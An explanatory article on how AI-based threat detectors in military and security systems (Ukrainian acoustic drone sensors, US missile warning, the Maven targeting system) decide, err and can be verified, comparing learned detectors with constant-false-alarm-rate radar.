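# Predictability and verification of AI-based threat detection in military and security systems

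## What AI-based threat detection is and where it is used

Threat detection is the task of deciding, from sensor data or other information, whether a threat is present and of what kind. Radar crews, baggage screeners and intelligence analysts do this, and automatic equipment has helped them for decades. AI-based threat detection leaves part of the decision to machine-learning software trained on examples, such as recordings of drone engines or satellite photographs on which people have marked the tanks. How far people should rely on such software depends largely on two properties. *Predictability* is how well people can forecast what a system will do, and how often it will err, in given conditions. *Controllability* is how far people can set its error rate, confine it to known conditions, correct its faults and override it.

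### One detection, from microphone to gun crew

Russia sends propeller-driven Shahed-136 attack drones into Ukraine at low altitude, where hills and the curve of the Earth hide them from many radars. The drones are loud, so two Ukrainian engineers put a microphone and a mobile phone on a six-foot pole to pick up the noise, as General James Hecker, then commander of US air forces in Europe, recounted in Defense One's *Ukraine’s cheap sensors are helping troops fight off waves of Russian drones* (2024). A pole costs less than $500, and Ukraine had about 9,500 of them at the time. The network, Sky Fortress, now has about 14,000 sensors, according to NATO's lessons-learned centre, JALLC (2026).

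Suppose a Shahed passes one of the poles at night. The sensor is an ordinary Android phone in a flat box, which continuously records its surroundings, according to Janes (2023). Acoustic detectors generally split the recording into short windows and measure the energy at each frequency because, unlike wind, a piston engine and its propeller produce evenly spaced tones. A classifier uses these measurements to assign a label, "drone" or "no drone", and a *confidence score* of, say, 0.87. This score is not necessarily the probability that the label is correct. If it exceeds the *threshold* set by the designers, perhaps 0.8, the system raises an alarm.

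A central computer then compares what neighbouring poles picked up, works out where the sound came from and draws a track. The track goes to Virazh, Ukraine's national air-defence network, and to the tablets of mobile gun crews, who are the operators in this chain. Their commander decides whether they drive to a firing point and whether they shoot.

If engineers write the classifier's rule themselves, using a physical and statistical model of engine noise and background noise, the classifier is a *conventional detector*. In a *learned detector*, machine learning fits the rule to example data, in this case recordings with and without drones. NATO JALLC describes Sky Fortress and a similar Ukrainian system, Zvook, as combining triangulation with AI.

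A detector's *operating conditions* are the stated range of environments, targets and sensor states in which it is meant to work. For an acoustic drone detector, these might be moderate wind, Shahed engines and a clean microphone. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use. If Russia fitted a new engine to its drones, much of the detector's training data could go out of date at once.

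Each decision about a sound can end in one of four ways.

| | A drone is there | No drone is there |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Correct alarm: the crew gets the track of a Shahed | False alarm (false positive): the crew gets the track of a motorbike |
| No alarm | Missed detection (false negative): the Shahed flies past | Correct silence: the motorbike drives past and the crew stays put |

Lowering the threshold moves cases from the bottom row to the top row in both columns, so the system misses fewer drones but raises more false alarms. The term *false-alarm rate* can mean either the probability of an alarm per decision when no threat is present or the number of such alarms per unit of time. A low probability per decision can still produce many false alarms a day. A phone that judges one window of sound per second makes 86,400 decisions a day. With a false-alarm probability of one in 10,000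 per decision, a single pole would produce about nine false alarms a day, and 14,000 poles would produce about 121,000. Triangulation needs several microphones at once, which filters out sounds that only one of them picks up. The *base rate*, which is how often real threats occur among the cases examined, also matters. For a pole in a quiet district, it may be a few seconds of drone noise in a month.

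Field results rarely include all the counts needed to evaluate a detector. NATO JALLC cites reports that Ukrainian defenders once intercepted 80 of 84 drones. Interception requires both detection and an accurate shot, so the microphones may have missed the other four drones, or the guns may have missed them after they were detected. The figure also excludes false alarms.

False alarms matter because people act on them. In February 2026, US Customs and Border Protection used a laser to shoot down what it thought was a Mexican cartel's drone near El Paso. A US official told NPR that the object now appears to have been a party balloon (Michigan Public, 2026). People can make such mistakes without AI, but a machine's alarm adds the risk of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence. For example, a crew might see a balloon but fire anyway because their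 tablet shows a drone. If the object belongs to another armed state, shooting at it may also cause *escalation*, an increase in the intensity or scope of a crisis or conflict.

Buyers of such a system therefore want evidence before they rely on it. *Verification* is checking that a system meets its specification, for instance that it flags 95 per cent of recordings of Shahed engines at two kilometres. *Validation* is checking that it does what its users need in real conditions, such as getting a usable track to a gun crew on a windy night. *Formal verification* is a mathematical proof that a system has a stated property for every input in a defined set. For example, it might prove that changing the volume of any recording in a test library, within given limits, cannot change the result from "drone" to "no drone". A *runtime monitor* is a separate check that runs during use and flags inputs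 or outputs outside the expected range, such as the signal from a microphone full of rainwater.

### Why armed forces want it

The most obvious reason to use AI-based detection is the volume of imagery. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites this estimate and adds that some American drones over Iraq and Afghanistan filmed around the clock without anyone ever watching the footage. A detector with a mediocre error rate can still be a great improvement, since the alternative is often that nobody looks at the images. But the same volume means that nobody will go back over what the software does not flag.

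Militaries also use AI to speed up targeting. CSIS quotes an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which a US Army corps, with about 20 people and AI-enabled software, matched the targeting performance of a cell that had drawn on more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 Iraq war. This result comes from exercises and measures speed, not accuracy.

In missile warning, the most important reason to use AI is that it can detect weak signals. Hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre, appear dimmer to sensors than older missiles, and a more sensitive detector can track them earlier and for longer. AI also makes cheap sensors more useful, such as a phone on a pole that picks up sound, which would be of little use if a person had to listen to it.

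### Missile warning and air defence

Satellites provide early warning of a missile attack by detecting the heat of a rocket's exhaust. The US Space Force is introducing a system named FORGE to replace the ground software that processes their data, and Space Operations Command announced that its 11th Space Warning Squadron had accepted the new data processing for operations on 23 September 2025. Space Operations Command did not mention AI in the announcement. The developer, SciTec (2025), advertises "AI/ML throughout the stack" and credits it, together with new image processing, with detecting "more and stealthier threats sooner", but gives no figures.

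In the most sensitive step, which was still a plan, the Space Force wants FORGE to support the 2nd Space Warning Squadron by early 2027, according to Sodders in *Sense, Make Sense, Win*. The Space Force calls the squadron's round-the-clock work a "no-fail mission". Officers told Sodders that FORGE would also let them match a satellite's detection with ground radar data. They need such a match to satisfy *dual phenomenology*, the rule that two physically different kinds of sensor must confirm a missile attack, for example by detecting heat from orbit and a radar echo.

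The record is firmer in air defence. Lange (2024), in *New AI-Enabled Cameras Improve Airspace Monitoring in Washington Area*, reported that the military has been replacing cameras from 2002 around Washington, D.C., with ones that use AI for visual recognition, and that operators at the Eastern Air Defense Sector in New York State watch the system. They turn to the cameras when radar shows something they cannot identify. According to Defence Connect's *US upgrades air defence in Washington with new AI visual identification system*, two of the new cameras were working in late 2024, with seven more planned each year. The same sector has a command platform, CBC2, which draws on many data feeds and, according to First Air Force, uses machine learning to help staff keep track of the airspace.

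### Imagery and the Maven Smart System

Analysis of satellite and drone imagery is the best-documented use because of one American programme, Project Maven. The Pentagon founded it in 2017, and at first its main task was to find possible targets in long hours of drone video. Google left the project in 2018 after protests by its employees, and the data company Palantir took its place. Troops now use the Maven Smart System, which combines radar, imagery, intercepted signals and documents on one map. Computer-vision models find possible targets in live video and put a yellow box around each. A user can check the label, select the target, compare the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the attack on the same screen.

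Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in March 2026 that before Maven, staff moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Those hand-offs took time, but each gave another person the chance to question the detection.

The United States went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026, and Maven helped its forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to CSIS, that was ten times what was possible before the system existed. The total reached 13,000 over 38 days, Stanley said in Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. Maven had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 in September (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026), and all US combatant commands have it (Defense One, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, 2026).

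These figures show that Maven is in wide operational use, but they count targets, people and hours and include no error rate. Some strikes went badly wrong. On the first day, at least 175 people died at a school next to a Revolutionary Guard base. Breaking Defense says the reported cause was out-of-date intelligence, which would be a fault in the data rather than in a classifier. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that critics blamed overreliance on AI for targeting errors and needless civilian deaths. Stanley answered that his office tests its algorithms diligently and that people and machines can catch each other's mistakes. Outsiders cannot judge who is right without published counts of correct and false labels. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that in November 2026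 the Pentagon would not even confirm who directs the Maven programme.

AI-based detection is also used on American forces. A Chinese firm, MizarVision, claims on its website to have located US weapons in the Middle East before the war and to have exposed how carrier groups refuel. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that the firm does not name its clients or data sources.

### Bags, networks and written intelligence

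In baggage screening, a scanner makes an image, software marks a suspicious shape and an officer opens the bag. Gates that scan people for concealed weapons work the same way. Mark Bailey of the National Intelligence University wrote in HSToday's *Beyond the Sandbox*, an opinion column without performance figures, that the US Transportation Security Administration has started to deploy AI to screen bags. Bailey worried that a system trained narrowly on known contraband would miss new ways of hiding it. Officers can check an alarm within minutes by opening the bag, which makes false alarms easier to measure. Bags that raise no alarm mostly stay shut, so missed threats are discovered only if testers planted them or something happens later.

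On a computer network, threat detectors examine log entries and data packets. Older intrusion detectors compare these with a list of known attack patterns, while a learned detector can flag departures from the normal traffic in its training data, including attacks that nobody has listed yet. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, lists cybersecurity among the military activities that AI supports. Armed forces seldom publish what they use to guard their own networks, so this use is hard to document.

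Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are the newest form of AI in threat detection. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Maven has used Anthropic's model Claude, and that US Central Command relied on it to generate and rank targets in the war with Iran. A former technology chief of Maven said that such models can take in thousands of detections from computer vision and find patterns in them over time. They are also used for forecasting. Fortune (2024) reported that the contractor Rhombus Power used generative AI to predict Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months ahead with 80 per cent certainty. Such forecasts are hard to assess, because one correct forecast cannot show whether events the firm rates as 80 per cent likely happen 80 per cent of the time.

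A language model used to analyse intelligence is also a threat detector, and it can raise a false alarm. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation into one such case during the Iran war. An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials checked the underlying intelligence more closely and halted the operation. The process had the same steps as the Ukrainian one, except that the chatbot answered in sentences and gave the operator no threshold to raise.

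US policy favours expanding the military use of AI quickly. On 9 January, the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, issued its AI Acceleration Strategy. In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered an "AI-first" force and seven "Pace-Setting Projects". New commercial models are to reach troops within 30 days of public release. Hegseth listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to remove, and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

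One of the seven projects is Agent Network, which the Department of War announced in June 2026 in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. Its software agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and give commanders options "within seconds". The department promised rigorous testing and stated that Agent Network does not itself select or strike targets. Although the department called this a launch, it described most of the benefits in the future tense. It had set a July deadline for first demonstrations of all seven projects, but Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that it had missed the deadline and had made no statement about the projects' status.

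## How conventional and learned detectors decide

Conventional and learned detectors both end by comparing a number with a threshold and raising an alarm if the number is higher. Engineers can calculate how often a conventional detector will err, using the same model of signal and noise from which they derived its rule, but they have to measure the error rate of a learned detector.

### Choosing the false-alarm rate first

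A radar sorts echoes into cells, each covering a small range of distances and speeds, and measures the power in each cell. Even a cell with no target contains some power, because the receiver produces noise and because land, waves and rain send back unwanted echoes, called clutter. The detector has to decide whether the power in a cell comes from noise and clutter alone or also from a target.

In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proposed settling the trade-off between false alarms and missed detections by setting the highest acceptable false-alarm probability, then using the rule that detects the most targets within that limit. They proved that the best rule uses the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the measurement if a target is present divided by its probability if there is only noise. The proof requires a full description of how probable each measurement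 is in both cases, but no estimate of how likely an attack is, which suits armed forces that have no good way to make one.

For a single radar cell, the rule reduces to comparing the power with a threshold γ. TU Berlin's *Detection Theory for Radar* gives the resulting false-alarm probability as

P_fa = e^(−γ/σ²)

where σ² is the average noise power. To get a false-alarm probability of one in a million, engineers set γ at 13.8 times the average noise.

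Radar designers can set a threshold for a chosen false-alarm probability only if they know the average noise. Suppose the true average is three times what they assumed, perhaps because of rain. The threshold is then only 4.6 times the true average, and the false-alarm probability rises 10,000-fold, from one in a million to one in 100. Purdue University's *Constant False Alarm Rate (CFAR) Detection*, a set of lecture slides, gives the general formula for this effect. Because the false-alarm probability is so sensitive to the noise level, radars commonly estimate the noise as they operate.

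### Constant-false-alarm-rate radar

A *constant-false-alarm-rate* (CFAR) detector adjusts its threshold to the local noise. MathWorks' *Constant False Alarm Rate (CFAR) Detection*, documentation for engineering software, describes cell averaging as probably the most widely used version. It works as follows:

1. The software picks a cell to test and skips a few cells on either side of it, because a strong echo can spill over into them. TU Berlin's *CFAR Detection* gives two to four of these "guard cells" as typical.
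2. It averages the power in *N* cells beyond the guard cells. This average is the noise estimate.
3. It multiplies the average by a factor *a*.
4. It raises an alarm if the power in the tested cell exceeds the result, and moves on to the next cell.

The false-alarm probability per tested cell is

P_fa = (1 + a/N)^(−N)

This formula assumes that the noise power in the tested cell and its neighbours is independent from one cell to the next, has the same average and follows an exponential distribution. MathWorks explains that the power is exponentially distributed because it is the sum of the squares of two receiver noise components, each of which follows a bell curve.

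Let μ be the true average noise power and *m* the average that the software measures in the neighbouring cells. The probability that noise in the tested cell exceeds *a* times *m* is e^(−am/μ). Since *m* varies from one measurement to the next, engineers average this probability over all possible values of *m*, which gives the formula above. The formula does not contain μ, so the false-alarm probability does not change if rain triples the noise in every cell.

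With *N* = 16 and a desired false-alarm probability of 10⁻⁶, *a* is about 21.9. If the noise power were known exactly, 13.8 would be enough. The higher value allows for the times when 16 cells give too low an estimate, but it also makes the radar miss some targets it would otherwise detect. For a fluctuating target whose echo averages 100 times the noise power, Purdue's formulas give a detection probability of 87 per cent when the noise power is known exactly and 81 per cent when it is estimated from 16 cells.

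The assumptions fail most obviously at a boundary, such as a coastline. Suppose the average noise in the tested cell is three times that of its neighbours. The factor *a* is then effectively a third of its intended value, and the false-alarm probability becomes

(1 + 21.9/(3 × 16))^(−16) ≈ 2.4 × 10⁻³

which is about 2,400 times the design value. A radar that tests a million cells per sweep should produce one false alarm per sweep on average. A thousand cells with this problem would add 2.4 more.

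The detector can also make the opposite error and miss a target. If the neighbouring cells are three times as noisy as the tested cell, the chance of detecting the target described above falls from 81 to 53 per cent. A second aircraft in the neighbouring cells can also hide a target, because its echo raises the average. In a simulated example in Purdue's slides, only one of three closely spaced targets crosses the threshold.

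Engineers have CFAR variants for boundaries and close targets. "Greatest-of" CFAR averages the cells on each side separately and uses the larger average. This reduces false alarms at boundaries, but close targets still hide each other. "Smallest-of" CFAR uses the smaller average, which makes close targets easier to detect but increases false alarms at boundaries. Order-statistic CFAR uses a ranked value such as the median, which one strong echo barely changes. Purdue rates it good on both problems in its comparison.

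The noise may also follow a different distribution from the one the detector assumes. According to the textbook *Radar System Analysis, Design and Simulation*, clutter can follow several others, including the lognormal, Weibull and K distributions. Some of these produce very strong echoes much more often than the assumed distribution does. For example, if the clutter power follows a Weibull distribution with a shape parameter of 0.5, a radar using the threshold of 13.8 has a false-alarm probability of about 5 × 10⁻³ instead of 10⁻⁶, even when its estimate of the average noise is exact.

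Conventional detectors fail too, sometimes with error rates thousands of times higher than intended. Their advantage is that engineers can calculate these failures before the radar is switched on. The engineers must still anticipate conditions such as a coastline, a second aircraft or unusual clutter, and even a precise calculation will be wrong if it is based on the wrong model.

### How a learned detector gets its rule

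Nobody has an equally simple model for the sound of a drone over a town or the appearance of a tank under trees. To train a detector for the Ukrainian microphones, engineers would instead start with thousands of short recordings labelled "drone" or "no drone". They would divide these into a training set and a *held-out* set, which is not used in training.

The classifier is usually a neural network, a long calculation with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It turns each recording into a score between 0 and 1. At first the parameters are arbitrary, and so are the scores. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the *loss*, a number that is larger the further the scores are from the labels. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the score for the correct label. If a recording contains a drone, a score of 0.87 gives a loss of 0.14, and a score of 0.01 gives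 a loss of 4.6.

The training algorithm calculates how a tiny change in each parameter would affect the average loss, moves all the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces it, and repeats this many thousands of times. The designers use the loss as a substitute for the number of errors, which is what they care about. They cannot easily minimise the number of errors directly, because a tiny change in the parameters usually leaves it the same and gives the algorithm no direction to follow.

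To choose a threshold, the designers then run the network on held-out recordings without drones and rank the scores. If they have 100,000 such recordings and accept a false-alarm probability of one in 1,000, they put the threshold where 100 recordings score above it. The fraction of held-out drone recordings that score above the threshold gives the detection rate. This is the Neyman-Pearson procedure again, except that the designers set the threshold by counting recordings instead of using a formula.

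*CFARnet* (Diskin, Beer and colleagues, 2022) points out that in simple settings the best possible classifier is equivalent to Neyman and Pearson's likelihood-ratio test. With enough data and a flexible enough network, training approximates the likelihood ratio without anyone writing down the two probabilities. This is why learned detectors can work well where no good physical model exists.

### What the measured error rate describes

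The error rate measured on held-out data applies to a particular pole on a particular night only to the extent that the sounds there resemble those in the data.

The mix of cases in a test set can change a classifier's measured accuracy even when the classifier stays the same. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. Its measured accuracy is 94 per cent on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86 per cent on a set of 100 cats and 900 dogs. With the actual ratio of cats to dogs in Germany, it would be 90.7 per cent. The false-alarm rate of a drone detector similarly depends on how many motorbikes, chainsaws and quiet nights its test set contains.

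Kroll and Berzins (2022) go further in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a study for the US Navy. They argue that performance in real use is "necessarily lower" than laboratory estimates because no finite data set covers everything that can happen. This is a sensible general expectation, but "necessarily" is too strong. The second tester in Wiesbrock's example underestimated the classifier, and a test set full of hard cases would also produce an estimate that is too low.

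Better training alone does not keep a learned detector's false-alarm rate constant when the noise changes. Diskin and colleagues studied detectors for a weak signal in noise of unknown strength. They proved that, with many measurements, the score of the detector with the fewest errors on average equals the score of a standard conventional detector plus a term that depends on the noise. In their simplest example, this term grows as the noise gets louder, so all the scores rise and a fixed threshold lets through more false alarms. Training minimises the average error over all conditions, but does not require the false-alarm rate to be the same in each. Even a perfectly trained network would therefore lack the constant false-alarm rate that cell averaging gives a radar.

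### When a score of 0.87 does not mean 87 per cent

A confidence score is *calibrated* if it matches the frequency of correct answers. To check this, engineers can collect 1,000 cases with scores close to 0.87 and count the drones. The score is calibrated at that level if there are about 870 and overconfident if there are only 600.

Training can make a network overconfident. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, the algorithm can still reduce the loss by pushing the scores closer to 0 and 1. The network then also gives extreme scores to new recordings, including those it misclassifies.

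A different base rate also breaks calibration. Suppose half the training recordings contain drones, and a score of 0.87 correctly gives an 87 per cent probability of a drone in that mix. If only one in 1,000 recordings from the pole where the detector is used contains a drone, the same score corresponds to a probability of about 0.7 per cent, even if the drones and the background sound the same as they did in training.

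The trade outlet Unmanned Systems Technology reports that Sightline Intelligence, which sells target-recognition software, describes confidence scores as relative certainty, not the statistical probability of being correct. Engineers can rescale the scores to match how often the detector was correct on held-out data, but the correction, like the error rate, depends on that data.

A poorly calibrated detector can still work as an alarm, because a threshold only requires that drones generally score higher than other sounds. Poor calibration becomes dangerous when a gun crew reads "0.87" on a tablet as an 87 per cent chance of a drone, or when another program combines the score with radar data as if it were a probability.

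### Tracing and repairing an error

Conventional and learned detectors differ most for the people who maintain them. The table compares a cell-averaging radar with a drone classifier.

| | Conventional detector | Learned detector |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | A written rule, derived from a noise model | Implicit in the examples, the labels and the loss |
| Known operating conditions | Those that satisfy the model's assumptions | Those that the data covered, which are hard to list |
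| How performance degrades | Engineers can calculate it for a given departure from the model | Engineers have to measure it in the new conditions |
| Tracing an error | Usually possible, to a noise estimate, a setting or a line of code | Possible as far as the input and the score, but seldom to a reason |
| Repairing a single fault | Change the rule and work out the side effects | Add examples and retrain, or put a filter around the network |
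| Effect of an update | Confined to the rule that changed, if the design is good | Retraining can change the response to any input |

The lack of a written specification causes many of the other difficulties. Kroll and Berzins explain that testers of traditional software compare its behaviour with a description of what it should do in each situation. In machine learning, developers choose a data set and a training objective, and the specification is whatever follows from these choices. Testers can check whether the classifier agrees with the labels, but they have no description of how it should classify a sound that nobody recorded.

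A cell-averaging radar might produce false alarms along a stretch of coast, much as a motorbike might set off the drone alarm every evening. An engineer can look up the noise estimate, see that it was too low and switch to greatest-of CFAR. This makes close targets harder to separate, but the engineer can calculate by how much.

The learned detector has no faulty line of code to correct. Wiesbrock explains, using the example of a network that mistakes a cat for a dog, that developers do not know what the individual parameters mean and so cannot find where the calculation went wrong. To correct the false alarm, they can add recordings of the motorbike and retrain the network. But the parameters that produced the false alarm also contribute to the scores of real drones, so the new version may miss a Shahed that the old one caught. To find out, the developers have to repeat all their tests,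 including those the old version passed.

Wiesbrock concludes that one wrong answer does not show that such a system is defective, because some errors are always expected and only their rate matters. This is correct when a vendor has promised 99.9 per cent accuracy. It is less useful to a commander whose system mistook an airliner for a threat and who wants assurance that this particular mistake cannot happen again.

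A common workaround is to add simple rules around the network without changing it. Sightline, for example, sets limits on an object's size and movement and checks whether it persists over several video frames. A rule for the Ukrainian network could discard any "drone" that follows a road at 50 kilometres an hour. Such a rule is easy to understand and remove, but it would also discard a real drone flying along a road at that speed.

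### Repeatable but unforeseen

Most learned detectors are *deterministic* in use, so randomness does not usually explain their unpredictability. Their parameters are fixed after training. Unless the designers add a random step, the same recording gives the same score every time, apart from tiny rounding differences between computers. Investigators can therefore replay a recording after an incident and reproduce a false alarm.

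However, perhaps nobody foresaw that false alarm. *Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues, 2022) treats an outcome as predictable only if people can foresee it when they deploy the system, even if it follows logically from the way the system works. Every score follows logically from the parameters, but with millions of parameters and an enormous number of possible sounds, people cannot work through the cases in advance.

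Radar noise is random, so no engineer can say which cell will produce the next false alarm. But if the assumptions hold, the engineer knows that about one cell in a million will do so. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines predictability as the extent to which people can anticipate indicators such as performance and safety, whether for a single query or for a much larger system. By this definition, a cell-averaging radar's false alarm rate is predictable even though its individual false alarms are not. A learned detector's false alarm rate may be well measured in one place and unknown in another.

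Generative models, such as the chatbot that misidentified the Chinese ship's cargo, add real randomness. They usually choose each word by chance from several likely candidates, so the same question can produce different answers. In *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI into Weapons*, Cummings (2026) warns of "uncontrolled non-determinism" in generative and agentic AI and considers both highly unsuitable for weapons. Developers can switch off the random choice in many models, which makes the answers repeatable but no easier to predict.

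### Predictability and understandability

The most detailed treatment of these ideas for military use is *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), published by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. It pairs predictability with *understandability*, meaning that AI should do what people expect of it, and for reasons they can follow. The study examines how much of each quality a given use requires and how to make sure a system has it.

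One of its main findings, as summarised in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021), is that both qualities change over time and with the circumstances, and that no universal scale exists for measuring them. How well people can anticipate a system depends on what they know about it and on the environment where it works. The engineer who trained a drone classifier may expect trouble with motorbikes, while a gun crew who received a tablet last week does not. Both will find the detector easier to predict on an empty hillside than beside a motorway. A manufacturer's claim that a detector is "predictable" therefore means little unless the manufacturer specifies for whom and under what conditions.

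According to Spazian and colleagues, investigators also have to establish, after someone has used an autonomous weapon, why it behaved as it did and whether those responsible reasonably anticipated the effects. A replay of the recording shows that the classifier gave the sound a score of 0.87, but not which features of the sound produced that score. Investigators need to know those features to judge whether the crew should have expected the mistake.

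The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) makes a similar distinction in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019). It defines predictability "in a narrow sense" as knowing the process by which a system carries out its task, which is close to Holland Michel's understandability, and predictability "in a broad sense" as knowing the outcome. The ICRC argues that every autonomous weapon is somewhat unpredictable in the broad sense, because its surroundings trigger it, and that machine learning adds unpredictability in the narrow sense.

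A system can be easy to understand but hard to predict, or the reverse. Anyone can understand how a landmine works, but the person who lays it does not know who will step on it. With a learned baggage screener, if the scanner and the bags hardly change, the false-alarm rate next week will probably be close to last week's, even if nobody can explain the alarms. That rate is enough for setting staff levels at a checkpoint, but not for correcting a fault or judging whether to trust one alarm that contradicts other evidence.

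Holland Michel made a stronger claim in a follow-up study on data problems. UNIDIR's (2021) announcement of the study quotes Holland Michel as saying that autonomous systems are unique because "their failure modes are wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". The study calls such failures "known unknowns" because they are certain to occur, but people cannot be sure when or how. A conventional radar's false alarms are also inevitable, and nobody can predict when they will occur. A learned detector differs because its designers often cannot list the kinds of input that will cause failures, let alone attach a probability to each.

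### Are learned detectors really less predictable?

Learned detectors are usually said to be less predictable than conventional ones. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025), for example, warns that AI-powered weapons may misclassify targets in unfamiliar conditions, and there is ample experimental evidence of such failures. The claim holds up well when cell-averaging radar is compared with a neural network, but it needs qualification as a general rule about military equipment.

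One argument for learned detectors is that they often find more targets. A conventional detector that consistently misses faint targets is predictable, but a defender might willingly give up some predictability for earlier warning. Simulations by Diskin and colleagues support the claim of better detection. In one experiment, the detectors had only 20 noise samples from which to estimate an unknown noise pattern, and an ordinary neural network outperformed Kelly's detector, a classical method with a constant false-alarm rate.

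That comparison allowed a separate threshold for each noise condition, but a crew in the field may not know which condition applies. Diskin and colleagues also tested each detector with a single threshold that had to keep its false-alarm probability below 1 per cent in every condition. Because an ordinary network's false-alarm rate varies with the noise, its designer has to set the threshold for the worst condition and accept missed targets in the others. The ordinary network performed worse on this test than a version that the researchers had trained to have a steadier false-alarm rate.

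Conventional systems are not simple either. *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, an essay from IEET, a US institute for technology ethics, points out that software developers often release programs with thousands of known and unknown errors. The CFAR formula covers one step in a radar. Other software links detections into tracks, identifies aircraft and draws the display, and no short equation predicts its faults. This is a fair objection to comparing a neural network with an idealised radar. But a system with a learned detector needs most of that software too, so it has the old sources of error as well as the new one. Programmers can also repair an ordinary bug once they have found it.

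The ICRC's review suggests that existing autonomous weapons are predictable in large part because of how armed forces use them. It found that these weapons generally relied on simple, rule-based software, but also that they mostly attacked objects such as incoming missiles, worked at sea or around military bases, and operated in autonomous mode for limited periods. Similar limits would make a learned detector more predictable. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* similarly argues for judging a system's reliability for a given task and user rather than in general. A learned detector that watches one runway through one type of camera may be easier to predict than a conventional radar on an unfamiliar coast.

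Designers can also combine the two approaches. *CFAR Feature Plane* (2019) describes a framework in which fixed calculations first reduce the radar data to two numbers, chosen so that changes in the noise do not affect the false-alarm rate. Machine learning can then set the boundary between "target" and "no target" on a graph of these two numbers. The false-alarm rate stays constant wherever the boundary is set, provided the noise behaves as the fixed calculations assume. However, the learning algorithm cannot use the rest of the data, which might have helped it find more targets.

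CFARnet, the version that did best in the worst-case test, keeps more of the data. Diskin and colleagues generated many noise-only examples for each noise condition and added a penalty to the training loss when the distribution of scores differed between conditions. This network was slightly less accurate than the ordinary one, but its false-alarm rate was nearly constant. In one experiment it processed 10,000 samples in 0.8 milliseconds, while the most accurate conventional method took 25.

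These results come from simulations in which the researchers controlled every property of the noise. The team notes that very low false-alarm rates, which matter most for warning systems, remain difficult to achieve and require large amounts of data in each training step. The penalty evens out the false-alarm rate only across the conditions the designers simulate. If they vary wind and rain but leave out motorbikes, motorbikes can still set off the alarm.

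## Errors in unfamiliar conditions and under deception

Designers can prepare a learned detector only for conditions they have thought of and have data on. Other conditions keep arising in war, such as an early snowfall or a tank with its turret blown off. The enemy also has a strong incentive to create conditions in which the detector fails.

### How conditions change

Let *x* be an input, such as a recording or a radar image, and *y* its correct label. Training fits a detector to *p*(*y* | *x*), the probability of each label given the input, but only for inputs that are reasonably common in the training data. A second distribution, *p*(*x*), describes how common each input is. Both distributions can change once the detector is in use.

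New weather or a new background changes the distribution of input images, *p*(*x*). A tank in snow should still be classified as a tank, but the network has to do this with images unlike any it trained on, and training did not constrain its scores for them. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a study for the US Air Force, gives the example of a model without training data from below-freezing weather.

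A new sensor or viewing angle has the same effect, and people may not notice the change. Even dirt on a lens or an update to the sensor's software can have this effect, according to the National Academies, and such shifts often build up slowly.

The training data has no label for a new type of target. A classifier trained on 40 types of vehicle will therefore label a 41st type as one of those 40 unless its designers have included an "unknown" output.

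A system can misclassify a familiar input when the correct label has changed. Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which a model labels a coalition partner's Soviet-era T-72 tank as hostile because its training data contained T-72s only on the enemy side. To avoid this error, the system would need other information, such as where friendly units are, rather than a sharper image.

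Finally, the mix of cases can change while each case looks or sounds as it did before. *Improving acoustic drone detection generalization through pretraining and data augmentation* (Reuter, Ohlenbusch and Rollwage, 2026) reports false-alarm rates for a detector similar to the one on the Ukrainian poles, though for small commercial drones. The detector's threshold was set so that 1 per cent of one-second windows without a drone raised an alarm, or about 36 an hour. The rate stayed at about 1 per cent on unfamiliar recordings of traffic, including motorcycles, but was 16 per cent for chainsaws and 17 per cent for washing machines, which make a steady mechanical hum like a drone's. If a chainsaw ran in a tenth of the windows at a roadside pole, the overall rate would rise from 1 to about 2.5 per cent.

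### Why data on threats are scarce

Armed forces often cannot fill gaps in their data by collecting more, as developers of driverless cars can by filming more streets. Real attacks are rare, other states keep their equipment secret, and the first good recording of a new weapon may come from an attack that uses it.

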